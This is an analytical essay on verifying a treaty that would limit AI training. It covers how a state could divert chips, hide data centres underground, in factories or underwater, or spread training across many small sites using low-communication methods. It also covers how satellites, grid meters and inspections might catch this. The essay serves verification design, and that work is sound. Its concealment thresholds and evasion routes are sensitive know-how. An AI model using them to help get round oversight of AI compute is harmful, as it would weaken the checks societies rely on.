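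A state could try to take chips from a declared factory or build an undeclared one. At a declared factory, the main records are the number of wafers that go in and the yield (the share of dies that work). Only the manufacturer knows the yield precisely. Unless inspectors checked the rejects, they could not tell whether a die reported as faulty was actually a good one that had been diverted. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* notes that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does, so a high reject rate there would not look strange. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, which gives inspectors more time to count.

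If a state took 5% of the Huawei 910Cs that China's memory supply allowed in 2026, it would gain 10,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, it would need about three years to collect 33,000, which might be enough for a slow programme but is far short of a million. Diverting the chips would also leave customers waiting, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

An undeclared factory could make more chips, but its size would make it hard to hide. It would need hundreds of specialised machines. Foreign companies make many of the best ones and often service them after the sale, so their records would help inspectors, though the present system has gaps. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that weak checks after a sale allow Chinese factories to keep restricted machines running. Huawei has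 set up a company that makes chipmaking equipment, SiCarrier. As more of the machines come from Chinese companies, fewer records will exist outside China.

Huawei has shown how a company can get around a chokepoint by using another company's factory. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so this would be enough for about 1.4 million chips if Huawei had the memory to go with them. TSMC had the production records but did not stop the orders in time. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to check who was really behind each order as well as how many wafers the factory processed.

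Control of the supply chain will probably be most effective over the next few years. Epoch AI expects the shortage of Chinese memory to ease through 2030, after which the weaker performance of Chinese chips will become the main limit on Huawei's output. An agreement would be easier to verify if inspectors entered Chinese factories before then, because inspectors who started later would have to estimate several years of past production.

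### How many chips could stay hidden

There are two published estimates of how many chips could escape a treaty. One comes from a supplement on covert projects that the AI Futures Project wrote for Plan A. It covers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, against a United States that carries out Plan A's policies well. In a passage that a reader quotes under *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, the team estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is in this range.

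The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029 in Plan A. A member of the team points out that it does not allow for the chance that the United States finds the project later. One branch of the scenario uses a smaller stock of about 500,000.

The other estimate comes from a researcher on MIRI's governance team, answering the objection that China would cheat. The researcher guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, and added that nobody knows. These might be chips that states hid before the agreement, or gaming chips bought in bulk and modified for AI, although the researcher thinks inspectors would quite likely notice such purchases.

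Most of the gap between MIRI's much lower range and the AI Futures Project's comes from the size of the world's chip stock. Epoch AI's figures for smuggling imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a ninth of the 2029 total in Plan A. MIRI's guess is 0.05% to 2.3% of that smaller stock, and the AI Futures Project's whole percentage range falls within it. Both groups seem to expect that inspectors would miss around 1% of the world's chips, give or take a large factor. The main practical difference is the date of an agreement, because if the stock grows ninefold first, the same percentage leaves a cheat with nine times as many chips.

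The estimates also differ somewhat in scope. The AI Futures Project considers what one well-prepared state could take without being clearly caught. MIRI's researcher considers everything that might escape under an agreement whose members fear superintelligence enough to accept very intrusive inspections. Neither figure is a measurement, and the Plan A team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

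The smuggling record suggests that both could be too low. Smugglers moved about 3% of the world's computing power to China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval, without a government programme to coordinate them. But many of those chips probably went to ordinary companies, which under a treaty would have to declare them or hide them from inspectors as well as customs officers. A treaty would also give inspectors access to the records of chipmakers and server makers, which today's investigators mostly see only when they have a case. A fair guess seems to be 1% for a well-run agreement, with a few per cent possible for a badly run one.

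### How a hidden stock wears out

Chips fail with use, so a hidden stock shrinks unless the state can replace them. A MIRI researcher therefore expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, but knows of no good estimates of how fast. A commenter in another discussion of covert projects suggests that most chips break after about five years of use.

If half of the chips failed every five years, a stock of 500,000 would fall to 250,000 after five years and 125,000 after ten. Over the decade, it would do about 54% of the computing it could have done without failures. If only 5% failed each year, about 300,000 chips would still work after ten years. The failure rate therefore matters a great deal to a programme meant to run for ten years, but hardly at all to one that needs a single year.

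A state could slow the losses by leaving some chips switched off as spares, though it would do less computing in the meantime. It could also repair servers with parts from broken ones, but returning a faulty chip to the manufacturer would create a record. Inspectors would need to track chip failures at declared sites too, because a state could record a working chip as broken and add it to the hidden stock.

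To replace the losses, the state would have to divert more chips after inspectors had arrived. If a programme's 500,000 chips failed at the faster rate, it would need about 65,000 replacements in its first year to stay the same size. That is several times what the state in the earlier example could gain by taking 5% of the 910Cs.

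## Hiding the building, the power and the heat

A chip does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. A state could put its chips in a mine or inside a steelworks, but it would still have to supply power and remove heat for as long as the training lasted.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The server's ordinary processors, memory and fans bring the rating to about 1.28 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that real jobs use about 80% of this and that cooling adds 60% to that. The result is about 1.6 kW per chip at the electricity meter, a third more than the average American household uses.

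Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly the rated power of the servers alone. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 150 MW because it includes the switches that connect the chips, and allows up to 200 MW for denser hardware. By these estimates, 500,000 chips would need 650 MW to 1 gigawatt (GW).

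The power a site needs depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of newer Nvidia chips and a capacity of 946 MW for its servers and networks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei's Ascend chips provide only 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW. The table scales both sites to the same amounts of computing.

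| Basis of the estimate | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents | Power for 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, for H100s | 130 MW | 650 MW |
| Teague and colleagues, for H100s or denser chips | 150 to 200 MW | 750 MW to 1 GW |
| Colossus 2, newer Nvidia chips | 85 MW | 425 MW |
| Horinger, Huawei Ascend chips | 210 MW | 1.05 GW |

These figures cover only servers and networks. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. A programme that relied on Huawei's chips would need about two and a half times as much power as one with recent Nvidia chips, so smuggled Nvidia chips would be easier to house as well as faster. Scher and Thiergart expect computing per watt to improve about 1.6-fold a year, but that would not help a state whose chips all dated from before an agreement.

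Heavy industry uses power on the same scale. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year draws about 480 MW continuously. Parshall counts about fifty industrial sites in the United States that average 150 MW or more, including steel mills, metal smelters, refineries and chemical works. A US naval reactor can supply from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so one of the larger ones could run 100,000 chips, and several could run 500,000. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread over many sites, though not easily.

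### What outsiders could look for

Construction is the easiest stage to see from orbit. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and satellites photograph the site many times in that period. Epoch AI dated the start of land clearing at Horinger to October 2023, the opening of the first building to June 2025, and the opening of two more to May and August 2026.

Satellite images can also contradict a builder's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from the same month showed unfinished foundations. Images of foundations sometimes also show how many rows of servers a hall will hold, which can't be seen once the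 roof is on.

The Federation considers images much less useful for finding a data centre from scratch, because the main building may look like any other large shed. But if analysts suspected a site that a state had finished before an agreement, they could still check archived images of its construction.

Cooling equipment helps distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count the cooling units in an image, measure their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, though where the researchers could check it against other evidence, its results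 were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes larger errors, and once produced an impossible estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin.

An image can sometimes show whether cooling equipment is running. Moving fans leave coloured smears, and water vapour condenses above working cooling towers. Epoch AI used both signs to decide which buildings at Horinger were operating. It also judged from the amount of cooling that one zone of the campus was not for AI.

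Smaller sites can use more ordinary-looking cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW and normally has cooling towers or large chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels. Some large sites are hard to recognise too. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

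Infrared cameras record heat directly, but there is little public evidence of how well satellites could use them to find data centres. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, an infrared satellite that can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. The Federation thinks the satellite could probably pick out useful features of data centres and recommends testing this. An infrared image might show that a supposedly empty warehouse was giving off tens of megawatts of heat, but not what was producing it. If a data centre were inside a steelworks, much hotter equipment might also mask its cooling system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, which seems the most realistic use for them.

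A large site on the public grid also needs a substation. In the United States this is usually an open concrete lot of transformers and metal frames, but in China and the Gulf it is often inside a building. The cables from the substation to the data hall may run underground. An analyst who finds a substation can estimate the most power a site could receive, but may not be able to tell which of several neighbouring buildings receives it.

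The company that runs the grid has better evidence. The power leaving a substation should equal customers' metered use plus a small loss in the wires, so a larger gap points to a hidden user. BC Hydro, British Columbia's public electricity company, used this comparison to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A site with 100,000 chips would use thousands of times as much power as one of these growers.

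But the growers did not control BC Hydro. Parshall's analysis assumes that inspectors can trust the measurements, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company that breaks its rules. A government running a secret programme could falsify its own grid records. Inspectors would then need their own meters on the main lines, and a rival without inspection rights would have to rely on satellites and spies.

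A state could stay off the grid by generating power at the site, but generators are visible too. Gas turbines have air intakes and exhaust stacks that analysts can recognise from above. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 turbines, when the company had permission for 15 temporary ones. Generating power on site also adds heat. A gas plant that turns half the energy in its fuel into electricity releases about as much heat as the chips it supplies, and a nuclear reactor releases roughly twice as much.

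The remaining sign is equipment purchases. Besides chips, a data centre needs transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers. In Epoch AI's cost model, everything except the servers and networks costs about $12 billion per gigawatt of computing, so 500,000 H100-equivalents would require $5 billion to $13 billion in contracts, depending on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors collect suppliers' public statements and private records. An order for large transformers would not prove much, because factories and power stations also buy them. A state could also use suppliers it owns. Supplier records would be more useful for checking a site already under suspicion, for example by showing that a warehouse had ordered far more cooling than storage would need.

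### What civilian analysts have found

Epoch AI launched its satellite map of AI data centres in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the map then covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026, it had 96 sites and covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Those sites can draw up to 19.6 GW of electricity in total, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

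Epoch AI's results are impressive for a small research group working from commercial images and public documents, but most of the sites' owners were not trying to hide them. The group usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or an existing database, then studies it using images and building permits. In Mississippi, its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, searched the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while studying a nearby Meta data centre in Ohio.

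A secret programme would try to leave searchers no announcements or public permits to start from. Intelligence agencies could make up for some of these missing clues with informants and intercepted messages, and they have better satellites. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to a hidden site's chance of escaping notice. So is the missing 54%, because it includes many ordinary data centres that nobody has yet had time to study.

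Coverage is weakest for small sites and for China. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing. A slow programme with 50,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 55 MW with recent Nvidia chips, including cooling, or about 135 MW with Huawei's chips. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, shows three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources.

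Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. They rely partly on a test in which a program that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every one above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and the test did not involve a state trying to deceive the program. They write that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also call concealment under-investigated, so this range could change substantially in either direction.

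### Underground sites

Putting a data centre underground would hide the building but not the heat. Suppose 100,000 chips gave off 150 MW of heat and the state cooled them with air. If the air warmed by 15°C, the site would need about 8,300 cubic metres of it every second. Even with the air moving quickly, at 10 metres a second, the site would need more than 800 square metres of openings for outgoing air and the same again for incoming air.

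Water carries heat far better than air. With a temperature rise of 5°C, about seven cubic metres a second would be enough to cool 150 MW. A gigawatt would take about 48, the flow of a fair-sized river. An infrared satellite might detect the warm water where it is discharged. Satellites have tracked the warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear power station in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres. The plume from 100,000 chips would be far smaller, and a state could mix it with the outflow of an existing power station.

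Teague and colleagues describe underground sites in mines or excavated caverns, with their own power supply and construction that passes for mining or civil engineering. Digging a new cavern would produce a lot of rock and traffic, so a state with disused mines or military tunnels would have an advantage. Once the site was running, technicians could repair the machines in person, as they would in any other data centre.

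### Sites disguised as industry

A state could also put the chips in what looks like an ordinary industrial building. Teague and colleagues consider this the easiest option, because lorries, staff and equipment would attract little attention there and the site would need little unusual construction. An existing factory would already have a substation and perhaps a cooling plant. If the factory ran around the clock, as an aluminium smelter does, the steady power demand of AI training would not stand out.

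The more power an industrial site uses, the more chips it can hide. Parshall assumes that a site must use at least five times as much power as the chips for them to go unnoticed. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about 32 MW, and the fifty or so American industrial sites that average 150 MW or more could plausibly hide it. Inspectors could visit all of them. China probably has many more such sites, since it makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminium.

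By the same rule, a host for 100,000 H100s would have to use about 800 MW, as much as a smelter that makes half a million tonnes of aluminium a year. A host for 500,000 would have to use 4 GW, probably more than any single factory does. The rule is only a rough guide, because it assumes that someone independent is watching the meter. A state that controlled both the factory and the grid could go further, perhaps by cutting the factory's production to free up power. Parshall points out that such a cut would appear in production statistics, and satellite images or trading partners might reveal it even if the state falsified the figures.

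### Underwater sites

An underwater data centre seems well suited to secret training because the sea both covers and cools the machines. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model in one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether a rival would notice.

Underwater data centres exist on a small scale. In 2018 Microsoft's Project Natick lowered a steel capsule with 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, for two years. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, probably because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside to jostle the equipment. But it used only 240 kW and contained none of the chips that train large models, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules about 35 metres down off the island of Hainan.

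To run 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, a state would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater capsule has yet used as much as 2 MW. Undersea cables already carry gigawatts, so they could power the whole cluster. Cooling would be easier than on land.

Maintenance is the main obstacle. Thousands of connections link the chips, and when one fails, a technician often has to unplug a part, clean it or replace it. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Nitrogen might make the chips fail less often, but it wouldn't do the same for the optical connections. Current capsules have to be brought to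 the surface for repairs, so the state would have to install many spare connections and accept long delays. Teague and colleagues think that only a well-resourced state could manage this, and that it would make sense only if concealment mattered more than cost or speed.

Once the cluster was running, its heat would be hard to detect. The sea would spread the heat out according to a simple relation:

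temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues assumed conditions unfavourable to the state: 200 MW of heat, a cluster only 100 metres wide, and mixing in only the top 10 metres. Even then, a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming below 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation of sea temperature. Coastal currents are usually much faster. The heat would be easiest to see in a calm inlet or lake, where building would be simplest but the surface could warm by 0.7°C to 2.4°C.

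Listening would work slightly better. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might pick them up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so a rival would probably have to plant its microphones inside them. The US Navy's long-range listening network relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, and it works poorly in shallow water. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. To confirm what was there, a rival would probably have to send an underwater drone with sonar, which an alert state could detect.

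Satellite cameras and radar cannot see a capsule 30 metres underwater, but the building work would be much more visible. The capsules are pressure vessels, which submarine shipyards specialise in making, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables that such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and satellites can find those that switch off their transmitters. Repairs would bring ships back to the same place repeatedly. A state would do better to lay the cable before monitoring began, or to pass it off as part of a wind farm.

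Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centres are possible but much less likely than underground or disguised sites on land. That seems right, and the difficulty of maintaining hardware underwater would probably be enough on its own to make a state choose land. A site on land may be easier to find once it is running, but a state can build it with common equipment and repair it in hours.

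### Could anyone hide a gigawatt?

A site that uses a gigawatt is probably too big to hide. According to Epoch AI, only one data centre in the world, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, had more than a gigawatt of computing capacity in December 2026, and only two others had more than 800 MW. A rival would quickly notice another of that size. Such a site will stand out less as more are built. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

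But a state may not need to hide the site if it can hide what the chips are doing. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that will eventually use power on the scale of a gigawatt. Satellite images will show the construction, but the claim that the chips are for inference, with no current plans for training, comes from unnamed people. Even less is known about the Chinese site in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which estimates that the site has 221 MW of computing capacity and 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips possibly belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

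Better measurements might narrow the gap. Parshall cites a finding by Kimpson and colleagues that training and inference produce different rhythms in a data centre's power use. Parshall thinks instruments farther up the grid could detect the difference. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that inspectors could classify work from power use alone, because a state would try to disguise the work. An honest operator's power record is therefore weak evidence of what a cheating operator's would look like, and taking the measurements would require access to the local grid.

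The terms of the agreement matter more here than the instruments. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared data centre full of AI chips would be a violation whatever the chips were doing, so inspectors would only have to get inside to confirm it. If the state had declared the site, they would already be inside and could check the workload. A false purpose for a large site would therefore be most useful to a state that could keep inspectors out, for instance by saying that the building ran classified military networks. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections of such places. If an agreement exempted such places, a rival might watch a gigawatt site by satellite and still be unable to show that it broke the rules.

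Without such an exemption, a state would have great difficulty finding a site for the largest programmes. 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 1.3 GW before cooling at Colossus 2's efficiency, and more than 3 GW at Horinger's. A programme with tens of thousands of chips could fit inside a large factory or a disused mine, where satellites alone might never identify it. Above roughly 100,000 chips, a state would probably have to divide them among several sites or give a false explanation for a single visible site.

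## Training without a hidden data centre

A state that couldn't hide a large data centre could spread undeclared chips across many small sites, or lie about how it was using the chips in a declared data centre.

### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers who train on many chips usually use data parallelism, giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each group calculates how its copy should change. The groups then combine their changes, so that all the copies stay identical, and start on the next batch of data.

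A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and the groups have to exchange a number for each one after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. Over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years. Links in a modern data centre carry at least 400 gigabits a second, which is thousands of times faster.

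Companies with fast private lines between their sites can train across them more easily. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though the distances between them are not public. But those were large sites, which a secret programme would try to avoid.

### Synchronising less often

Sites with slow links can still train a model together if they communicate less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then averages its changes with those of the other sites. In tests, leaving as many as 500 steps between exchanges made the model only slightly worse.

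Streaming DiLoCo followed in 2025. Sites that use it send their changes in parts, round the numbers heavily to reduce the data sent, and keep training during the transfer. Clark, in *Import AI 398*, reports that it reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and points out that much AI policy relies on watching large data centres. A 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets a run mix different types of chip and continue when some fail, which would suit a state whose hidden chips were old or came from many sources.

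Real training runs over the internet are still small. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. It has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of what the MIRI draft allows. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow links caused little delay.

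Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI thinks a frontier-sized run of this kind is probably feasible, but doubts that small companies and volunteers will gather enough chips for one this decade. A state would not depend on volunteers, so its limit would be the number of chips it had managed to hide.

Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter than pre-training, because the chips that produce the model's attempts at tasks can use a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, with more than 800 machines or groups of machines producing attempts. A state that only wanted to train an existing model further could therefore scatter the work fairly easily.

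### What scattering costs

If a state divided 100,000 chips into groups of 16, it would have 6,250 sites. Parshall estimates that each chip uses 1.6 kilowatts, so each site would use about 26 kilowatts. That is no more than one of British Columbia's illegal cannabis growers used, and no satellite would pick out the site.

But the copies of a model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the available computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing to match one in a single data centre. The table applies this rule to 100,000 chips.

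| Number of sites | Chips at each | Power at each | Chips in one data centre that could do the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 16 MW | 64,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 41,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 160 kW | 26,000 |
| 6,250 | 16 | 26 kW | 18,000 |

The real losses could be larger. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator that extends the results of published experiments to much bigger networks. In the simulations, training across seven sites is about 1.7 times less efficient than training in one place. The factor rises to 3.9 with 101 sites and 6.6 with 625.

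Small sites also run short of memory. Under DiLoCo each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a site with 16 chips can only train a fairly small one. Feeding a small model more and more data brings diminishing returns. Rahman therefore also estimates how much computing an ordinary data centre would need to produce an equally good model. These results are for sites with no more computing power than 16 H100s, an internet connection of 100 megabits a second and up to two years of training:

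| Size of run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Computing that would give equal quality in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A state could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling with two small sites, but larger runs quickly become inefficient. The 4,706 sites in the last row would contain about 75,000 H100s. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days in a single data centre at 40% utilisation, but might take two years if spread across all the sites, partly because each copy of the model would have to be split between two sites that pass intermediate results over slow links.

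Rahman concludes that such networks could produce models as capable as current frontier ones. That conclusion seems too strong for 16-chip sites. The best model in the table would be equivalent to one trained with about as much compute as GPT-4. Newer methods would make it much better than GPT-4, but if training efficiency triples each year, it would only match a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP using 2025 methods. That is an eighth of the compute used for Grok 4.

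These results are very uncertain. The simulator is based on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and Rahman extrapolates from them to as many as 250 times more copies. The simulator also assumes that the state never runs out of fresh training data. But techniques have already improved faster than Rahman expected. In the original settings, sites compress their exchanges 16-fold, but Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression with almost no loss of quality.

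A state already breaking an agreement could use sites with more than 16 chips, as long as they didn't attract attention. A site with 1,000 chips uses about 1.6 MW, well below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect a site. A hundred such sites would also lose much less efficiency than thousands of tiny ones. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that even if a developer divided the work, each data centre would be too big to keep secret. That is probably right for sites with tens of thousands of chips, but doubtful for sites with a thousand.

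### The gap in the 16-chip rule

Sites of 16 chips matter mainly because the MIRI draft allows people to have them without registering. It counts chips at different sites as one cluster if their links are faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they work together over any network. Training across small sites was therefore always illegal under the draft. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledges that the rule would be hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

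MIRI chose a limit of 25 gigabits a second because that is slower than the links AI chips normally use but faster than almost any connection outside a data centre. Its governance team expected slower links to make training impractical. The newer methods need less than 100 megabits a second, under 1/250 of the limit.

The simulations also revealed a gap in the draft, which measured a cluster's size only by its computing power. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them could stay under the limit while having more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s, enough for a much larger model. MIRI has therefore added a second limit, which requires a cluster to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

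In April MIRI wrote that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the state to use five times as many sites. Rahman published the full study on 28 May. It also gives a fivefold increase in sites for a model of equal quality, but it puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The two cost figures may refer to runs of different sizes. The new limit reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

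The memory limit might do little against the largest networks. The simulator's cheapest design for 10²⁶ FLOP already has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory at each site, so the limit would not affect it.

Slowing the connections would have a larger effect, but it would also affect other internet users. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $31 million with a connection of 100 megabits a second, $119 million with 30 and $2.8 billion with 10. The average American connection uploads at 57 megabits a second, so a government would have to cut ordinary internet speeds drastically to stop a secret programme. A state that ran its own networks could exempt itself from the cuts.

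### Would technicians and inspectors expose the network?

MIRI thinks a state would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. It expects the network to have tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and argues that nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. It also thinks inspectors who found one site might discover evidence leading to the rest.

The number of sites depends on the size of the programme. Rahman's largest network has fewer than 5,000 sites. A state that hid 500,000 chips, with 16 at each site, would need about 31,000 sites. By Epoch AI's rule, those chips would do only as much useful work as 66,000 chips in one place.

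The network might need fewer technicians than this suggests. At the failure rate Meta recorded when it trained Llama 3, 100,000 chips would have about 47 failures a day. If each failure needed a visit and a technician could make two visits a day, a few dozen technicians could do the repairs. Installation would take more people. If four people needed a week to set up each of the 6,250 sites, the state would need about 500 installers for a year. On these rough assumptions, the state would need hundreds of installers rather than many thousands, and a security service could tell most of them a cover story.

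A state needs only good enough odds that nobody will talk. Rahman is more cautious than the April post, and rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against companies but low against states. One reason is that one government's programme can't easily reach people working on a secret project in another country.

Challenge inspections get a medium rating against states and would depend heavily on good leads. Suppose a country had a million rooms that could hold a 16-chip site, and 6,250 of them did. Rahman says the United States and Russia carried out 18 nuclear inspections a year on each other. If inspectors checked 18 rooms a year at random, they would have about an 11% chance each year of finding at least one site. A tip from a technician or a supplier would greatly improve those odds.

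Inspectors would also have to act quickly once they had a lead. Some newer training methods keep working even if sites drop out, so closing one site would not stop the run and would warn the people operating the others. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

Monitoring internet traffic would help little. Encryption hides what the sites are sending, and each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is easy to mistake for ordinary use. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching developers who split up their work to avoid regulation. But their method relies on records from cloud companies, and a state could put its chips in buildings that no independent company runs.

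Scattering chips protects a programme well against satellite detection but poorly against a good chip count. A state that scattered 100,000 chips over thousands of sites would need several times as many chips as it would in one building, and it would have to hide all of them from the count.

### What declared chips are really doing

Declared chips have none of these engineering problems because they sit in large buildings with fast links, plenty of power and staff. The state only has to hide what the chips are computing.

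Inspectors who have found a state's chips still have to determine what the chips are being used for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a cheat can get around almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. Those chips may be in a building that inspectors visit every week, because someone standing next to a server can see that it is running but, without special equipment, can learn almost nothing about the work.

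Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four parts:

| What inspectors have to establish | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|
| The state has described its declared work accurately | It reports a training run as customer use |
| The declared work follows the rules | It reports a run honestly and hopes nobody notices that it breaks a rule |
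| Known data centres have done no other large-scale work | It leaves some of the chips' time out of its reports |
| No large undeclared group of chips exists, whether in one place or scattered | It builds a secret site or a network of small ones |

Inspectors have to do all four, because a state needs to defeat only one and would probably choose the one where it was least likely to be caught. Even an excellent count of chips would therefore be of limited use if inspectors could not tell how the state was using the declared ones.

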